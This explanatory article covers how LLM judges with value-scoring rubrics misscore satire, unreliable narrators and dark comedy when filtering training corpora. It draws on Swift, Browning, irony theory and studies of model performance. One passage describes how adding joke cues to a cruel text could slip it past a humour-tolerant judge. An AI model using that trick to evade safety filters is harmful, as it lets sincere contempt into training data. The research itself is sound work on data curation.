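# Irony, satire and unreliable narrators: how LLM judges misscore them on value rubrics

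## What a value-scoring rubric does, and which texts defeat it

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, prompted to read a text and return a score or a label. The prompt contains a rubric, which is a set of criteria for what to look for and what each score means. With a value-scoring rubric, the judge rates how far a document expresses or supports good or harmful values. Developers can use these scores to decide which documents go into a training corpus, the text from which a new language model learns. These corpora can run to trillions of words, too many for people to read, so developers use models to read them.

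Most texts are easy to score. A washing-machine manual recommends nothing harmful, and someone who calls for an attack on the neighbours usually means it. Texts are harder to score when the writer doesn't hold the views on the page, as in satire that recommends what it attacks, stories narrated by a villain, and jokes about death. A judge that scores these literally will mark them as harmful, but one that makes allowances for jokes may pass a text whose writer is only pretending to joke.

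### From text to score

A judge prompt can be very short. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), a study of models that grade summaries of news articles, prints one in full. The prompt tells the model to act as a careful evaluator, names a single quality to grade (such as coherence), states the criterion for it, and sets a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). It then gives the article and the summary and asks for only one number. A script takes the first whole number from 1 to 5 in the reply, and tries once more if there is none. With a web page in place of the summary and a criterion about harmful values, much the same prompt becomes a value-scoring judge.

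*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) expresses this kind of scoring in symbols. Let x be the text, R the rubric and f_θ the judge, a model with fixed parameters θ. The judge's output yields a predicted score ŷ on a scale from L to U, and the method is evaluated by how well ŷ agrees with y, the score a human gave the same text. Building a corpus also requires a threshold t. If high scores mean harm, documents with ŷ ≥ t get one treatment and the rest get another. The threshold applies only to ŷ, so anything the judge detects about tone or irony affects how a document is treated only if it changes ŷ.

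Running a large model over every document costs too much. Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) wanted to pick elementary-school material from FineWeb-Edu, a large public collection of educational web pages. In *LittleLearner*, they estimated that labelling the whole collection with Google's Gemini Flash would cost about 46 million dollars. So developers have the large model score a sample, then train a classifier, a small, cheap model, to predict its scores.

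*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how this procedure produced FineWeb-Edu. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, scored 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The team then trained a small classifier on 410,000 of those scores, using an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, and a simple regression on those numbers. They kept the other 50,000 scores for checking, set 3 as the lowest passing score, and ran the classifier over 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). This took 6,000 hours of processor time and left 1.3 trillion tokens. On the pages held back for checking, the classifier reached an F1 score of 82%, a measure that combines the share of passing pages it found with the share of its selections that were correct. "Correct" here means that the classifier agreed with Llama, so if Llama consistently misreads satire, the classifier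 learns the misreading and applies it to the full corpus without using the rubric.

The recipe is still in use. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) follows it for German, with a Llama judge that scored 500,000 documents, and *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reuses the FineWeb-Edu prompt, adding little more than a note about the language. Those rubrics score educational value and similar qualities, but rubrics for harm work the same way. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had an OpenAI model score a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe) and give a short reason for each score. For most of the scoring, they used two cheaper scorers, a smaller language model with the same rubric and a classifier trained on the labels, and kept the higher score.

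Once scored, a document can be dropped, rewritten or annotated. Maini and colleagues had a model rewrite pages that scored 1 to 3 as explanatory material, and turn pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request. They also tried inserting a warning tag into unsafe text. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran the *Safety Pretraining* classifier over their own corpus and treated every document that scored 3 or above as harmful, which was 4.7% of distinct documents. In their main runs, they kept these documents and inserted into each a short first-person comment reflecting on the values in the text. In a comparison run, the model learned nothing from them.

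### Four texts

The standard example of satire is Jonathan Swift's 1729 pamphlet *A Modest Proposal*. Its speaker, a calm and public-spirited man, calculates that poor parents in Ireland have 120,000 children a year they cannot support. He proposes to sell 100,000 of them as meat at the age of one. He works out weights and prices, suggests seasoning, and says he has it on good authority that a healthy child is "a most delicious nourishing and wholesome Food".

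The *literal content* of a text is what its sentences say at face value. Swift's pamphlet literally recommends killing and eating children, and it includes a business plan. The *stance* is the attitude that the text as a whole expresses towards what it says or shows. The pamphlet's stance is nearly the opposite of its proposal. A textbook chapter, *Jonathan Swift*, describes the pamphlet as mockery of heartless attitudes to the poor and of British policy towards the Irish.

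Critics explain how one text can do both by separating two figures that a hasty reader merges. The *narrator* is the voice that tells the text, here the man with the calculations, who assures the public that he has nothing to gain because his own youngest child is nine. The *implied author* is the outlook a reader infers from the whole text. It differs from the narrator's outlook and is also distinct from the real writer, whose private opinions the reader may not know. The gap between narrator and implied author shows when the narrator remarks that landlords have "already devoured most of the Parents". Near the end, he also forbids anyone to bother him with other remedies, which he lists as taxing absentee landlords, buying Irish goods and teaching landlords some mercy towards their tenants. The implied author wants these remedies adopted.

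That list comes roughly 2,700 words into a pamphlet of about 3,400, and an automatic scorer may never weigh it against the rest. *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026) scores longer texts in pieces and averages the results, because the small FineWeb-Edu classifier accepts at most 512 tokens, perhaps 400 words. The remedies would then fill one or two pieces among many. Maini and colleagues take the highest score of any piece when a text is too long for their embedding models, so a single page of recipes would determine the whole pamphlet's score. The classifiers in *Repetition over Diversity* read only the first 1,024 tokens, which end long before the remedies.

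In Robert Browning's *Porphyria's Lover*, first printed in 1836, a man sits in a cottage during a storm. Porphyria comes in, lights the fire, lays his head on her shoulder and tells him she loves him. He decides the moment is perfect, finds "a thing to do", winds her hair three times around her throat and strangles her. He is quite sure she felt no pain. He sits with the body all night, and the poem ends with him remarking that God "has not said a word". Dickinson (2022) classes the poem as a dramatic monologue, in which one character does all the speaking, and reports that it is believed to be Browning's first study in abnormal psychology.

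Swift's "A Modest Proposal" shouldn't be taken as a sincere proposal, but readers of Browning's "Porphyria's Lover" have to believe that, within the story, the man killed her. They reject his claims that the killing was painless, that she welcomed it, and that heaven did not object. He is an *unreliable narrator*, one whose account or values depart from those of the implied author. The poem is also the plainest case of *depiction* without *endorsement*, because it shows a murder without approving of it. Yet no line in it condemns the murder. When Browning reprinted the poem in 1842, he put it under the heading "Madhouse Cells", from which a reader can infer a good deal about the speaker. The 1836 printing had only the title "Porphyria", and a judge has even less to go on when a web page copies only the sixty lines.

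Dark comedy makes jokes out of death, illness or cruelty, and it need not be arguing for anything. An invented specimen:

> Grandad died on Tuesday, which was inconsiderate, because Wednesday is bin day and the council won't take anything over twenty-five kilos. My sister suggested two bags. Mum said we were disgusting and then asked, in a small voice, whether he'd count as garden waste. We laughed so much that the nurse came in to see what was wrong. Then nobody could find his good tie, and Mum sat down on the stairs with the wrong one in her hands and stayed there until it got dark.

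Read literally, the paragraph is about a family that discusses cutting up a corpse and leaving it out for the rubbish collection, but its stance is grief. The narrator is reliable enough and shares that grief, so a judge looking for a villain or a target of satire would not find one. Much of the evidence for this reading is in the last sentence.

The fourth text, also invented, is there for comparison:

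A judge model uses a value-scoring rubric to rate the values a text endorses. Satire can defeat the rubric because its narrator may argue for views the author rejects. For example, a satirical narrator might say that doctors should stop treating people over eighty who can no longer pay their way, and compare this to putting down a suffering dog. The author may intend the comparison to expose the cruelty of valuing people by what they earn. If the judge treats the narrator's view as the author's, it will score the text as endorsing the cruelty it criticizes.

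The literal content of this paragraph matches its stance, since the narrator and the implied author hold the same view and no detail contradicts it. Unlike Browning's poem, which depicts a killing without endorsing it, this paragraph endorses a great many deaths. It depicts no killing and contains no slurs, weapons or blood, so on vocabulary alone the family joking about bin bags looks worse. But its reasoning is close to that of Swift's narrator, who also prices people by what they cost and what they bring in. Neither vocabulary nor the structure of the argument is therefore enough to sort these four texts correctly.

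### Two ways of being wrong

A *false positive* is a text that the judge flags as harmful even though its stance is harmless. A *false negative* is a harmful text that the judge passes. A judge that flagged Swift, Browning and the bereaved family would produce three false positives, and one that passed the paragraph about the over-eighties would produce a false negative.

Maini and colleagues report what looks like the first kind of error. An article about a student's motorised sunglasses opens with a mock prophecy that the earth will soon perish in a merciful ball of fire, and that anyone who steps outside will meet a huge glowing object that sends out radiation (the sun). Llama 3.1-8B scored the article 4 out of 5, citing "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure", which takes the comic opening literally. GPT-4o, a stronger model, called the article safe. The joke may not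 fully explain the score, since Llama models in these trials often gave a 4 or 5 to pages that human reviewers had scored 0, and another small model gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergarten.

False positives also accumulate because harmful documents are rare on the open web. In *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o scored random pages for toxicity and gave 94% of them a 0. Suppose that 1,000 documents in 100,000 are harmful, and that a judge catches 900 of them and wrongly flags only 4% of the harmless ones. It would then flag 3,960 harmless documents, so about four in five flags would be mistakes. Minder and colleagues found a worse result at the top of their scale. They had Claude Opus 4.6, another LLM judge, rescore 975 documents that the classifier had scored 5, and it confirmed 2.7% as severe and rated 61% benign. The typical false alarms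 were spam, safety data sheets, source code and domain ownership records. They don't report how often the classifier wrongly flagged literature.

If such a text is removed, the corpus loses some of its moral criticism, much of which works by showing what it condemns, and fiction that lets a reader see how a murderer excuses himself. Some evidence suggests that removing everything doubtful can also make a model less safe. When Maini and colleagues trained a model only on pages with a score of 0, harmful requests succeeded against it 43.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for a model trained on unfiltered text. They suggest that a model trained without unsafe material does not learn how to respond to it. The experiment removed everything above 0 at once, so it cannot show what the satire or the fiction contributed. The loss is smaller where developers annotate flagged documents and leave them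 in, because Swift's satire stays in the corpus, though the annotation may misread it.

A false negative lets sincere contempt into the corpus as ordinary prose. The judge might pass the paragraph about the over-eighties because it is so polite, or because someone has disguised it as a joke. If the paragraph is titled "A Totally Reasonable Plan" and followed by "only joking (mostly)", its stance is the same, but a judge that has learned to make exceptions for humour now has two cues to make one here. Anyone who wants to get a cruel text past such a judge can add these cues in a minute.

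Lowering the threshold catches more sincere harm but also more satire. Developers who screen for harm have tended to accept this and set the threshold low. Maini and colleagues keep the higher of two scores so that they miss less harm. Minder and colleagues set a low threshold because they consider a needless comment on a harmless page less serious than a harmful page with no comment. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how writing about AI in the training data affects a model's behaviour, went further with a plain keyword filter that flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. The researchers accepted many false positives in order to miss as little as possible, though they thought the method unsuitable for production use. It is harder to measure how much sincere harm a filter misses, because someone has to read the documents it passed. Minder and colleagues drew their audit samples only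 from documents that scored 3 or above, so they have no count of the harmful documents that scored lower.

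## How a text shows that it does not mean what it says

Readers take *A Modest Proposal* as satire because something in the text, or something they bring to it, stops them from taking the narrator at his word. Philosophers and linguists disagree about what that is. Each of their main accounts of irony identifies different evidence, and a judge would need the same evidence to infer a document's stance from its literal content.

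### Breach, echo and pretence

The philosopher Paul Grice held that an ironist openly breaks a rule of conversation. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) argued that people who talk to each other assume some common purpose and expect each other to follow certain maxims: give enough information, be relevant, be clear, and do not say what you believe to be false. A speaker who quietly breaks the maxim of truthfulness misleads people. A speaker can also *flout* it, which means breaking it so blatantly that nobody could suspect an attempt to deceive. Listeners then look for something else he might be trying to get across.

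In Grice's example, X has betrayed a secret of his close friend A to a business rival. A says "X is a fine friend" to people who know about the betrayal. They can see that A doesn't believe it, and A knows they can. Unless the remark is pointless, A must want to convey some related thought, and the most obvious one is the negation of what he said, that X is not a fine friend.

On this account, a reader has to detect a falsehood and also notice that the writer is being open about it. The reader can't do either from the words alone. Grice says a hearer relies on the meanings of the words, the maxims, the context, background knowledge, and the assumption that both parties share all of these. If "X is a fine friend" is copied onto a web page without the story of the betrayal, a reader will take it as a compliment.

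Many ironic remarks can't be understood by taking the opposite of what they say. Popa-Wyatt (2014), in *Pretence and Echo*, collects examples from the literature, among them the remark that Tim Henman "is not the most charismatic tennis player in the world". The remark is true, and the speaker doesn't mean the opposite. A passenger who asks an over-careful driver with a full tank whether they should stop for petrol is also being ironic, but a question has no contradictory. In the example of the bereaved family and the bin bags, the narrator calls Grandad's death "inconsiderate", but nobody concludes that he died considerately. The contradictory of Swift's proposal is that the Irish should not sell babies for meat, which is too obvious to be the point of his pamphlet.

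Popa-Wyatt considers another objection more serious. If an ironist asserts nothing, he hasn't broken any rule against asserting falsehoods, so the hearer has no violation from which to begin the reasoning Grice describes. Grice had a possible reply, because he allowed that an ironist may only "make as if to say" something. He also gave a counterexample to his own theory, in which two people pass a car with a shattered window and one of them says, "Look, that car has all its windows intact." The remark is openly false and its opposite is obvious, but it is baffling rather than ironic. Grice concluded that irony must also express a hostile or critical judgement.

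Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson made that judgement the centre of their theory. In *Irony and the use-mention distinction* (1981), they argue that an ironist echoes a thought and shows what he thinks of it. The title refers to a distinction philosophers draw between *using* and *mentioning* words. A writer uses words to speak for himself about the world, and mentions them to speak about the words, or about someone else's saying them. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) illustrates use with "Bananas have a peel" and mention with the observation that "Bananas" has seven letters.

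Careful writers signal when they are mentioning a claim rather than making it. A writer who begins a sentence with "The claim that the vaccine is an experimental gene therapy" shows that the claim is somebody else's, though Gligorić and colleagues point out that people writing informally online often leave out even the quotation marks. Ironists omit the signal on purpose. When Mary says in a downpour that it's a lovely day for a picnic, she echoes a hope or a forecast from that morning, and her listeners work out that she rejects it. The Henman remark echoes his more devoted fans. The remark about the car window fails as irony because nobody had claimed that the windows were intact, so there was nothing to echo.

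A reader therefore has to work out whose view the writer is repeating. Jorgensen, Miller and Sperber (1984), in *Test of the Mention Theory of Irony*, tested this in a reading experiment, since their theory, unlike the traditional one, holds that irony needs earlier material to echo. The usual objection is that this material can be very hard to find. Sperber and Wilson (1998), in *Irony and relevance*, answer that an ironist can echo an unspoken expectation or hope. They use this to explain why ironists blame by apparent praise far more often than they praise by apparent blame. For example, "John was certainly knocked out early", said of a player who reaches the semi-final, works as irony only if some particular person expected or wanted him to lose early.

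The answer has a drawback, because the more loosely one defines an echo, the harder it becomes to name an ironic remark that lacks one. Swift's 1729 pamphlet, for example, echoes a habit of mind common among economic writers such as William Petty, who had calculated what each Irish person was worth in pounds. It can't have been echoing a real proposal to eat Irish infants, because nobody was campaigning for that. A reader who has never heard of Petty can still recognise the habit, but would struggle to say whose it was.

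In *On the pretense theory of irony* (1984), Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig take up Grice's phrase "make as if to say". They describe the ironist as someone who pretends to be an injudicious person speaking to an uninitiated audience, and who intends the real audience to see through the pretense. To do so, the reader has to notice the invented speaker, the invented listeners who would believe him, and what the writer thinks of them both. Swift's calm, calculating narrator, who addresses a public he expects to thank him, fits this description almost perfectly.

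The main objection to the pretence theory is that it makes little sense to mock a person one has just invented, so a defender of the theory has to identify the real view being mocked. The philosopher Gregory Currie proposed that the ironist pretends to hold some defective outlook, F, and so brings to mind a similar outlook, G, that people hold or might hold. Popa-Wyatt replies that Currie doesn't say how F and G must be alike. Her own solution combines the rival theories. The speaker echoes G by pretending to hold F, which may be a caricature.

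*Swift's A Modest Proposal in the Pragmatics of Irony* (Ruiz Moneva, 2004) notes that theorists from both camps have tried their ideas on *A Modest Proposal*. The joint account suits it better than either half alone. F is the outlook of a man who would sell infants by weight, and G is the outlook of landlords and officials who see tenants only as a source of income. Swift pretends to hold F so that readers will recognise G, and readers who do so don't need to reverse the meaning of any sentence. Mazzarella and Pouscoulous (2023), in *Ironic speakers, vigilant hearers*, likewise treat recognising the speaker's attitude as central to understanding irony. A judge scoring values should therefore look for the attitude to G, since F is only the means of expressing it.

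### How a reader works out what Swift means

Most of these examples are single remarks. In *A Rhetoric of Irony* (1974), the literary critic Wayne Booth described how readers reconstruct what he called *stable* irony in whole works. Irony is stable when the author intends it and hides it, and when the text gives readers no reason to undermine the hidden meaning once they have worked it out. Booth lists four steps, in which readers find that they must reject the literal meaning, try out other explanations for the oddity, decide what the author knows or believes, and settle on a new meaning that fits that decision. A reader of Swift's pamphlet, which Booth also discusses, goes through these steps more or less in order.

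Swift's "A Modest Proposal" opens with nothing a reader would reject. The narrator calls it "a melancholly Object" to see the streets crowded with beggars and their children in rags, and the implied author agrees with him. The first sign of irony is the word "Dam", when the narrator refers to a newborn as "a Child, just dropt from its Dam", as a farmer would speak of a calf. A charitable reader could put that down to coarseness. A few sentences later he reports, having asked the merchants, that a child under twelve "is no saleable Commodity". Then he recommends a healthy one-year-old "Stewed, Roasted, Baked, or Boiled", and most readers can no longer accept the literal meaning.

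So far the reader has only found the proposal monstrous, and monstrous proposals can be sincere. An essayist who argued in earnest that doctors should stop treating people over eighty would repel a decent reader just as much. In Booth's second step, the reader therefore asks whether the author might be mad, wicked or playing a hoax on the public, and whether any of these explains the text better than irony does.

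The narrator of Swift's *A Modest Proposal* is hard to dismiss as mad, because his arithmetic is sound. He starts with 200,000 couples who can have children, subtracts 30,000 who can support them and another 50,000 for miscarriages and early deaths, and correctly arrives at 120,000 children. Wickedness doesn't explain him any better, because of where he shows scruples. When a friend suggests eating adolescents as well, he declines, partly because some people might censure the practice "as a little bordering upon cruelty". Those words show an understanding of cruelty that the narrator doesn't apply to eating one-year-olds, so the reader has to attribute it to Swift.

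By now the reader is at Booth's third step, deciding what the author believes. The gibe about landlords devouring the parents and the list of forbidden remedies both help, as do two other remarks. The narrator is not worried about the old and the sick, since they are dying "as fast as can be reasonably expected". He admits that the meat won't keep for export, but says he could name "a country, which would be glad to eat up our whole nation" without salt. He means England, and the remark is barely ironic.

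Readers who know the real author's other work have further evidence. In 1720 Swift had published a pamphlet urging the Irish to wear only Irish cloth, one of the remedies that the narrator refuses to discuss. But Swift published both pamphlets anonymously, so many of his first readers had to decide from the text alone, as an LLM judge must when a text is unsigned.

At the fourth step, readers settle on a meaning that goes well beyond rejecting the proposal, roughly that those who govern and own Ireland already live off the bodies of its poor, that decent remedies exist, and that nobody in power will try them. Readers reach this meaning by judging each part of the text separately, not by reversing every sentence. The beggars in rags are real, and reversing that sentence would make Swift deny them. The recipes have to be rejected entirely. "Devoured" is a metaphor that the implied author means.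 The remedies are sound advice, and only the refusal to discuss them is ironic. Even the refusal is partly sincere, because the narrator says he will listen once there is "some glympse of hope" that anyone will sincerely try them, and the despair there sounds like the implied author's own.

### Narrators whose values are wrong

Booth had already defined the terms for stories like Browning's in *The Rhetoric of Fiction* (1961). He called a narrator reliable if the narrator's words and actions fit the norms of the work, meaning the implied author's norms, and unreliable if they do not. Booth's unreliable narrator is mistaken, or claims qualities that the author denies him. Brei, Henry and colleagues (2025) quote the definition in *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* and stress that Booth did not have lying in mind.

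Satirical news has the same gap between narrator and implied author. *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (Gupta, Liu and Joshi, 2026) treats the voice of such articles as an unreliable narrator, whose surface account differs from what the implied author thinks. In one example, an article reports that a woman has looked up from her phone to announce that she will read twenty books this year. The narrator takes this as a serious change of habits, while the implied author expects her to be back on her phone within the minute.

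Booth's definition is based on norms, but in everyday English "unreliable" suggests a witness who gets the facts wrong. The narrative theorist James Phelan separated these possibilities in work collected in *Living to Tell about It* (2005). He argued that a narrator can go wrong on three axes: facts and events, perception and understanding, and values. On each axis, the narrator can get something wrong or fall short. When a narrator *misreports*, *misreads* or *misregards*, the reader has to reject the account and replace it, much as in Booth's steps. When a narrator *underreports*, *underreads* or *underregards*, he only says or sees too little, and the reader supplies the rest.

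The lover in *Porphyria's Lover* is largely reliable about facts. Nothing in the poem casts doubt on his account of the storm, the fire Porphyria lights or the "soiled gloves" she lays aside. He is exact even about details that hurt him, such as his own silence when she calls him ("no voice replied"). He reports the killing in three words, "And strangled her", and readers believe him. But he never says what came between them beyond her "pride, and vainer ties".

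His perception fails as soon as she is dead. He is sure she felt no pain. He opens her eyelids and sees blue eyes "without a stain", though strangling often leaves small haemorrhages in the eyes. He thinks her head is smiling and is "So glad it has its utmost will". The simplest reading is that he truthfully reports what he thinks he sees, though some of this could also be called misreporting, since the state of her eyes is a fact and Phelan's axes overlap in such cases.

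Porphyria's lover is most wrong about values, and that is also where he gives the least sign of knowing he is wrong. He notices that for one moment Porphyria is wholly his, "Perfectly pure and good", and in the same sentence he finds "A thing to do". He goes straight from love to murder, and no other character objects, so the reader has to infer the implied author's disagreement from smaller details. For a few lines after the killing, he talks about her head instead of her, mentioning "its utmost will" and calling himself "its love", before he returns to "she". His last line is "And yet God has not said a word!" He would not say "yet" if he saw nothing wrong in what he had done; he has been expecting an objection all night and takes the silence as permission.

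Per Krogh Hansen, another narrative theorist, sorted unreliable narration by where readers find the evidence: in the narrator's own voice, in a conflict between voices, in a resemblance to a character type known from other books, or in knowledge that readers bring from outside the text. Brei and colleagues used the first three categories to label 817 short texts, including blog posts, hotel reviews and extracts from fiction. At least two annotators with training in English literature labelled each text. They agreed fairly well, with kappa values between 0.71 and 0.75 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so trained readers can identify these signs with some consistency.

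The one good sign in the lover's own voice is that he says she felt no pain and immediately adds that he is "quite sure" of it. This is a small example of a defensive tone, one of the verbal tics that Brei and colleagues look for, along with hedging and gaps in memory. Grice had noticed that when someone volunteers that a thing is certain, instead of simply saying it, his listener wonders how certain he is.

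Readers of "Porphyria's Lover" have no conflicting voices to compare. Porphyria speaks only through her lover, who reports her "Murmuring how she loved me", and by line 41 of 60 he has killed the only person who could contradict him. He also doesn't quite match any of the types of unreliable narrator that Brei and colleagues adopt from the critic William Riggan. The nearest is the madman, who has violent feelings, a sense of betrayal and often a frantic voice. The lover has the grievance, but his voice stays level throughout. Riggan's other types are the naïf, who is blind to wrongs, the pícaro, a self-justifying rogue, and the clown, who recasts events to suit himself. Readers have more to go on outside the text, including what they know about strangling and, from 1842, the heading "Madhouse Cells".

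A reader could check for all of these forms and still miss what matters most about the lover, that he thinks the killing was right. The labels in the annotation study show how easily that happens. Under one label, a verbal tic is evidence of doubt, and under another, a contradiction is evidence of error. The third covers character types, and only one of these, the naïf, is defined by a moral blind spot. A murderer who spoke plainly, remembered everything and met no contradiction would be as unreliable as a narrator can be in Booth's sense, but he could pass as reliable under the first two labels, and under the third unless a reader recognised his type.

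This combination of accurate facts and wrong values is what matters for value scoring. Swift's narrator, too, subtracts correctly but concludes that 100,000 children should be butchered. A judge that checked such texts for honesty or consistency would find little to mark down, and might trust the rest because the facts are accurate. A judge that scored the values in the narrator's voice would notice the harm but attribute it to the author. To get the stance right, a judge has to compare the narrator's values with those of the work, which may never be stated.

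A narrator can also judge himself too harshly. In Mark Twain's *Huckleberry Finn*, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery and believes he will go to hell for it. He reports his actions faithfully and condemns them sincerely, but the implied author admires them. Read literally, the passage endorses returning people to slavery. Booth used Huck as an example of a narrator who calls himself wicked while the author praises him behind his back.

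The table shows where to find the evidence for each of these devices. For some, the evidence is in more than one place, and the last column gives the place a reader would most often have to check.

| Device | Cue | Where the cue lies |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled mention | A frame such as "the claim that", or quotation marks | The sentence |
| Clash of style | A word from the wrong trade, as in "dropt from its Dam" | The sentence |
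| Verbal tic | Needless assurance, hedging, admitted gaps in memory | The sentence |
| Unlabelled echo | Someone else holds or hoped for the view, and the writer plainly rejects it | Outside the text, or earlier in it |
| Open falsehood | The writer and the readers both know the truth ("X is a fine friend") | Outside the text |
| Pretended speaker | Misplaced scruples, and good remedies that the speaker dismisses | The whole text |
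| Dark comedy without a target | A turn in tone, as when the mother sits on the stairs with the wrong tie | The whole text |
| Contradiction by another voice | A second character disputes the narrator's account | The whole text |
| Known character type | The narrator resembles the naïfs, rogues, clowns or madmen of other books | Outside the text |
| Accurate facts with wrong values | Small slips in how the narrator refers to people, or signs that he expects blame | The whole text |
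| Heading or place of publication | "Madhouse Cells", or the name of a satirical newspaper | Outside the text |

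## How well language models recognise irony and unreliable narrators

A judge has to work out a text's stance before it can score the text. Researchers have tested this step separately from judging harm, by asking models whether a remark is ironic, what sort of narrator is telling a story, or what a satirical article is mocking. The results depend heavily on the model. On some tests, small open models score little better than chance, while two frontier models (the most capable of their day) got almost full marks for explaining satirical news in 2026.

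### Unreliable narrators in short texts

Brei and colleagues had experts label 817 short texts to form a dataset called TUNA, for Texts with Unreliable Narrators. It contains 499 snippets of fiction, 106 blog posts, 100 hotel reviews and 112 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2025 the team tested six language models on it, including Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI had released that January. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the mistakes are still instructive.

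The models had to say whether a narrator shows verbal tics such as hedging, whether another character or the narrator's own past casts doubt on the account, and whether the narrator is a naïf, a madman, a pícaro, a clown or none of these. Brei and colleagues scored the answers with macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for each label so that a rare label counts as much as a common one. The best averages across the four kinds of text were 64 out of 100 for verbal tics, 36 for doubts about the account, and 31 for character types.

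Brei and colleagues conclude that models do best when the cue is in the wording and worst when they have to infer the narrator's state of mind. The difference is smaller than it looks, because the harder tasks also have more labels to choose from. Based on the published label counts, random guessing would score about 47 on verbal tics, 26 on other voices and 18 on character types. The best results beat guessing by only 17, 10 and 13 points, so the models had trouble even with verbal tics. Without examples to follow, GPT-4o mini scored 18 and o3-mini 17 on character types, no better than chance.

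Much of the models' limited success came from reliable narrators. After training on labelled fiction, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, scored 57 on narrators the experts considered reliable and between 11 and 16 on each of the four unreliable types.

To find out what was going wrong, Brei and colleagues asked models to explain their choices. Such explanations may not show how a model really chose, but some patterns recur:

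- On verbal tics, models saw hedging and defensiveness in phrases that the experts considered ordinary. They often missed digressions, and sometimes they named a tic and then decided it was too slight to count.
- On other voices, they tended to expect that some character might disagree with the narrator, and answered as if one had.
- On character types, they often chose "madman" because a narrator described strong feelings, and they had trouble with narrators who showed traits of more than one type.

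One blogger in the dataset describes being stopped for driving at 85 miles an hour, resolves never to speed again, and a few lines later complains that keeping to the limit on those roads is dangerous. Llama-3.1-8B correctly found a verbal tic but classed the narrator as reliable. The experts had chosen "clown", the type who keeps recasting events. A reader can justify that label only by comparing the remorse with the complaint.

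The experts' labels are debatable too. One expert classed the writer of an angry hotel review as a pícaro, a cunning rogue, partly because the quotation marks around "free breakfast" seemed clever. Another review counts as contradicted by a second voice because a friend had recommended the hotel. The experts mostly agreed with each other, but a model that disagreed with them on labels like these would not necessarily be wrong.

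A model can also label a narrator correctly without knowing which of the narrator's values the implied author shares, which is what a value judge most needs to know. TUNA includes the passage from *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck, having failed to hand Jim over, decides that he would feel just as bad if he had done it. The experts reasonably classed Huck as a naïf, since he doesn't understand the society he lives in. But a model could give the same answer and still believe that the implied author wants Jim returned to slavery, and TUNA doesn't test for that mistake.

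The texts are also short. The longest is 1,050 tokens, perhaps 800 words, and many of the fiction snippets have no beginning or end, so cues that depend on the whole text may be missing.

### Satirical news in 2026

Gupta and colleagues tested newer models on longer pieces with a clearer purpose. They collected 500 articles from *The Onion*, an American satirical news site, and 500 from *The Betoota Advocate*, its Australian counterpart. They had four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters explain these articles, and two of OpenAI's frontier models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, explain 100 of the Australian ones.

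Every model had to name the satire target, which is the real event, person or habit that the article is about. In one version of the task, it also had to identify the type of narrator, describe what the narrator presents on the surface (roughly the article's literal content), say what the implied author believes (roughly the article's stance), and explain how the difference between the two creates the satire. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, marked the answers. The average marks for the Betoota articles were as follows.

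| What the model had to give | Four small open models | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satire target (1 to 5) | 1.93 to 2.14 | 4.14 | 4.54 |
| Surface account (1 to 5) | 3.37 to 3.94 | 4.96 | 5.00 |
| Implied author's belief (1 to 5) | 2.54 to 3.87 | 5.00 | 4.94 |
| How the gap creates the satire (1 to 5) | 2.27 to 3.25 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Narrator type (share judged correct) | 0.25 to 0.46 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

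Luna and Sol lost marks mainly on identifying the target of the satire. They did almost as well when simply asked to explain the satire as when the prompt broke the task into steps, but the small models did better with the steps.

The small models also did worst at identifying the target, where roughly half of their answers got the lowest mark. Usually the model had restated the article's invented events as fact. *The Onion* ran a piece about a man who reaches the bottom of an ice cream carton just as he is hitting his stride. When asked what real thing the article was about, one model named Billy Crenshaw, a local man in Clemson who was disappointed at finishing his ice cream. Crenshaw doesn't exist, and the article makes fun of people who talk about overeating as if it were a sport. Another answer, about the woman who looks up from her phone to announce that she will read twenty books,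 gave her 38,000 Instagram followers and a job in recruitment.

These models made such mistakes even though the prompt identified the articles as satire. They could write that an article mocks something and, in the same answer, report its plot as news. A model with that weakness could easily call Swift's "A Modest Proposal" satire and still treat its plan to sell 100,000 infants for food as serious.

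A model can understand the joke and still get a low mark for identifying its target. Full marks required naming the right people and events, and an answer that got the general topic right but the details wrong earned only 2. Australian politics is obscure to a small model, even with the web search that Gupta and colleagues provided. For value scoring, whether an article approves of a minister matters more than which minister it is about.

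The small models' answers about narrator type seem to have depended little on the articles. Llama-3.1-8B called the narrator a naïf in 354 of 500 Betoota articles and in 411 of 490 usable answers about *The Onion*. Qwen2.5-7B also chose "naïf" for most articles from both sites. Mistral-7B, given the same articles, called most narrators madmen (295 in Betoota and 343 in *The Onion*) and few of them naïfs (35 and 44). Gupta and colleagues conclude that each model defaults to one type regardless of the article's content.

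All four small models identified the narrator type more accurately for *The Onion* than for Betoota. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the models may know American satire better, but a model that nearly always answers "naïf" would also score higher on *The Onion* if that site had more naïve narrators. The two models known to prefer "naïf" scored 0.28 and 0.19 higher on *The Onion*, while Mistral, which prefers "madman", scored 0.08 higher. The study used only one publication from each country, so it can't separate these explanations or rule out differences in style or subject between the two sites.

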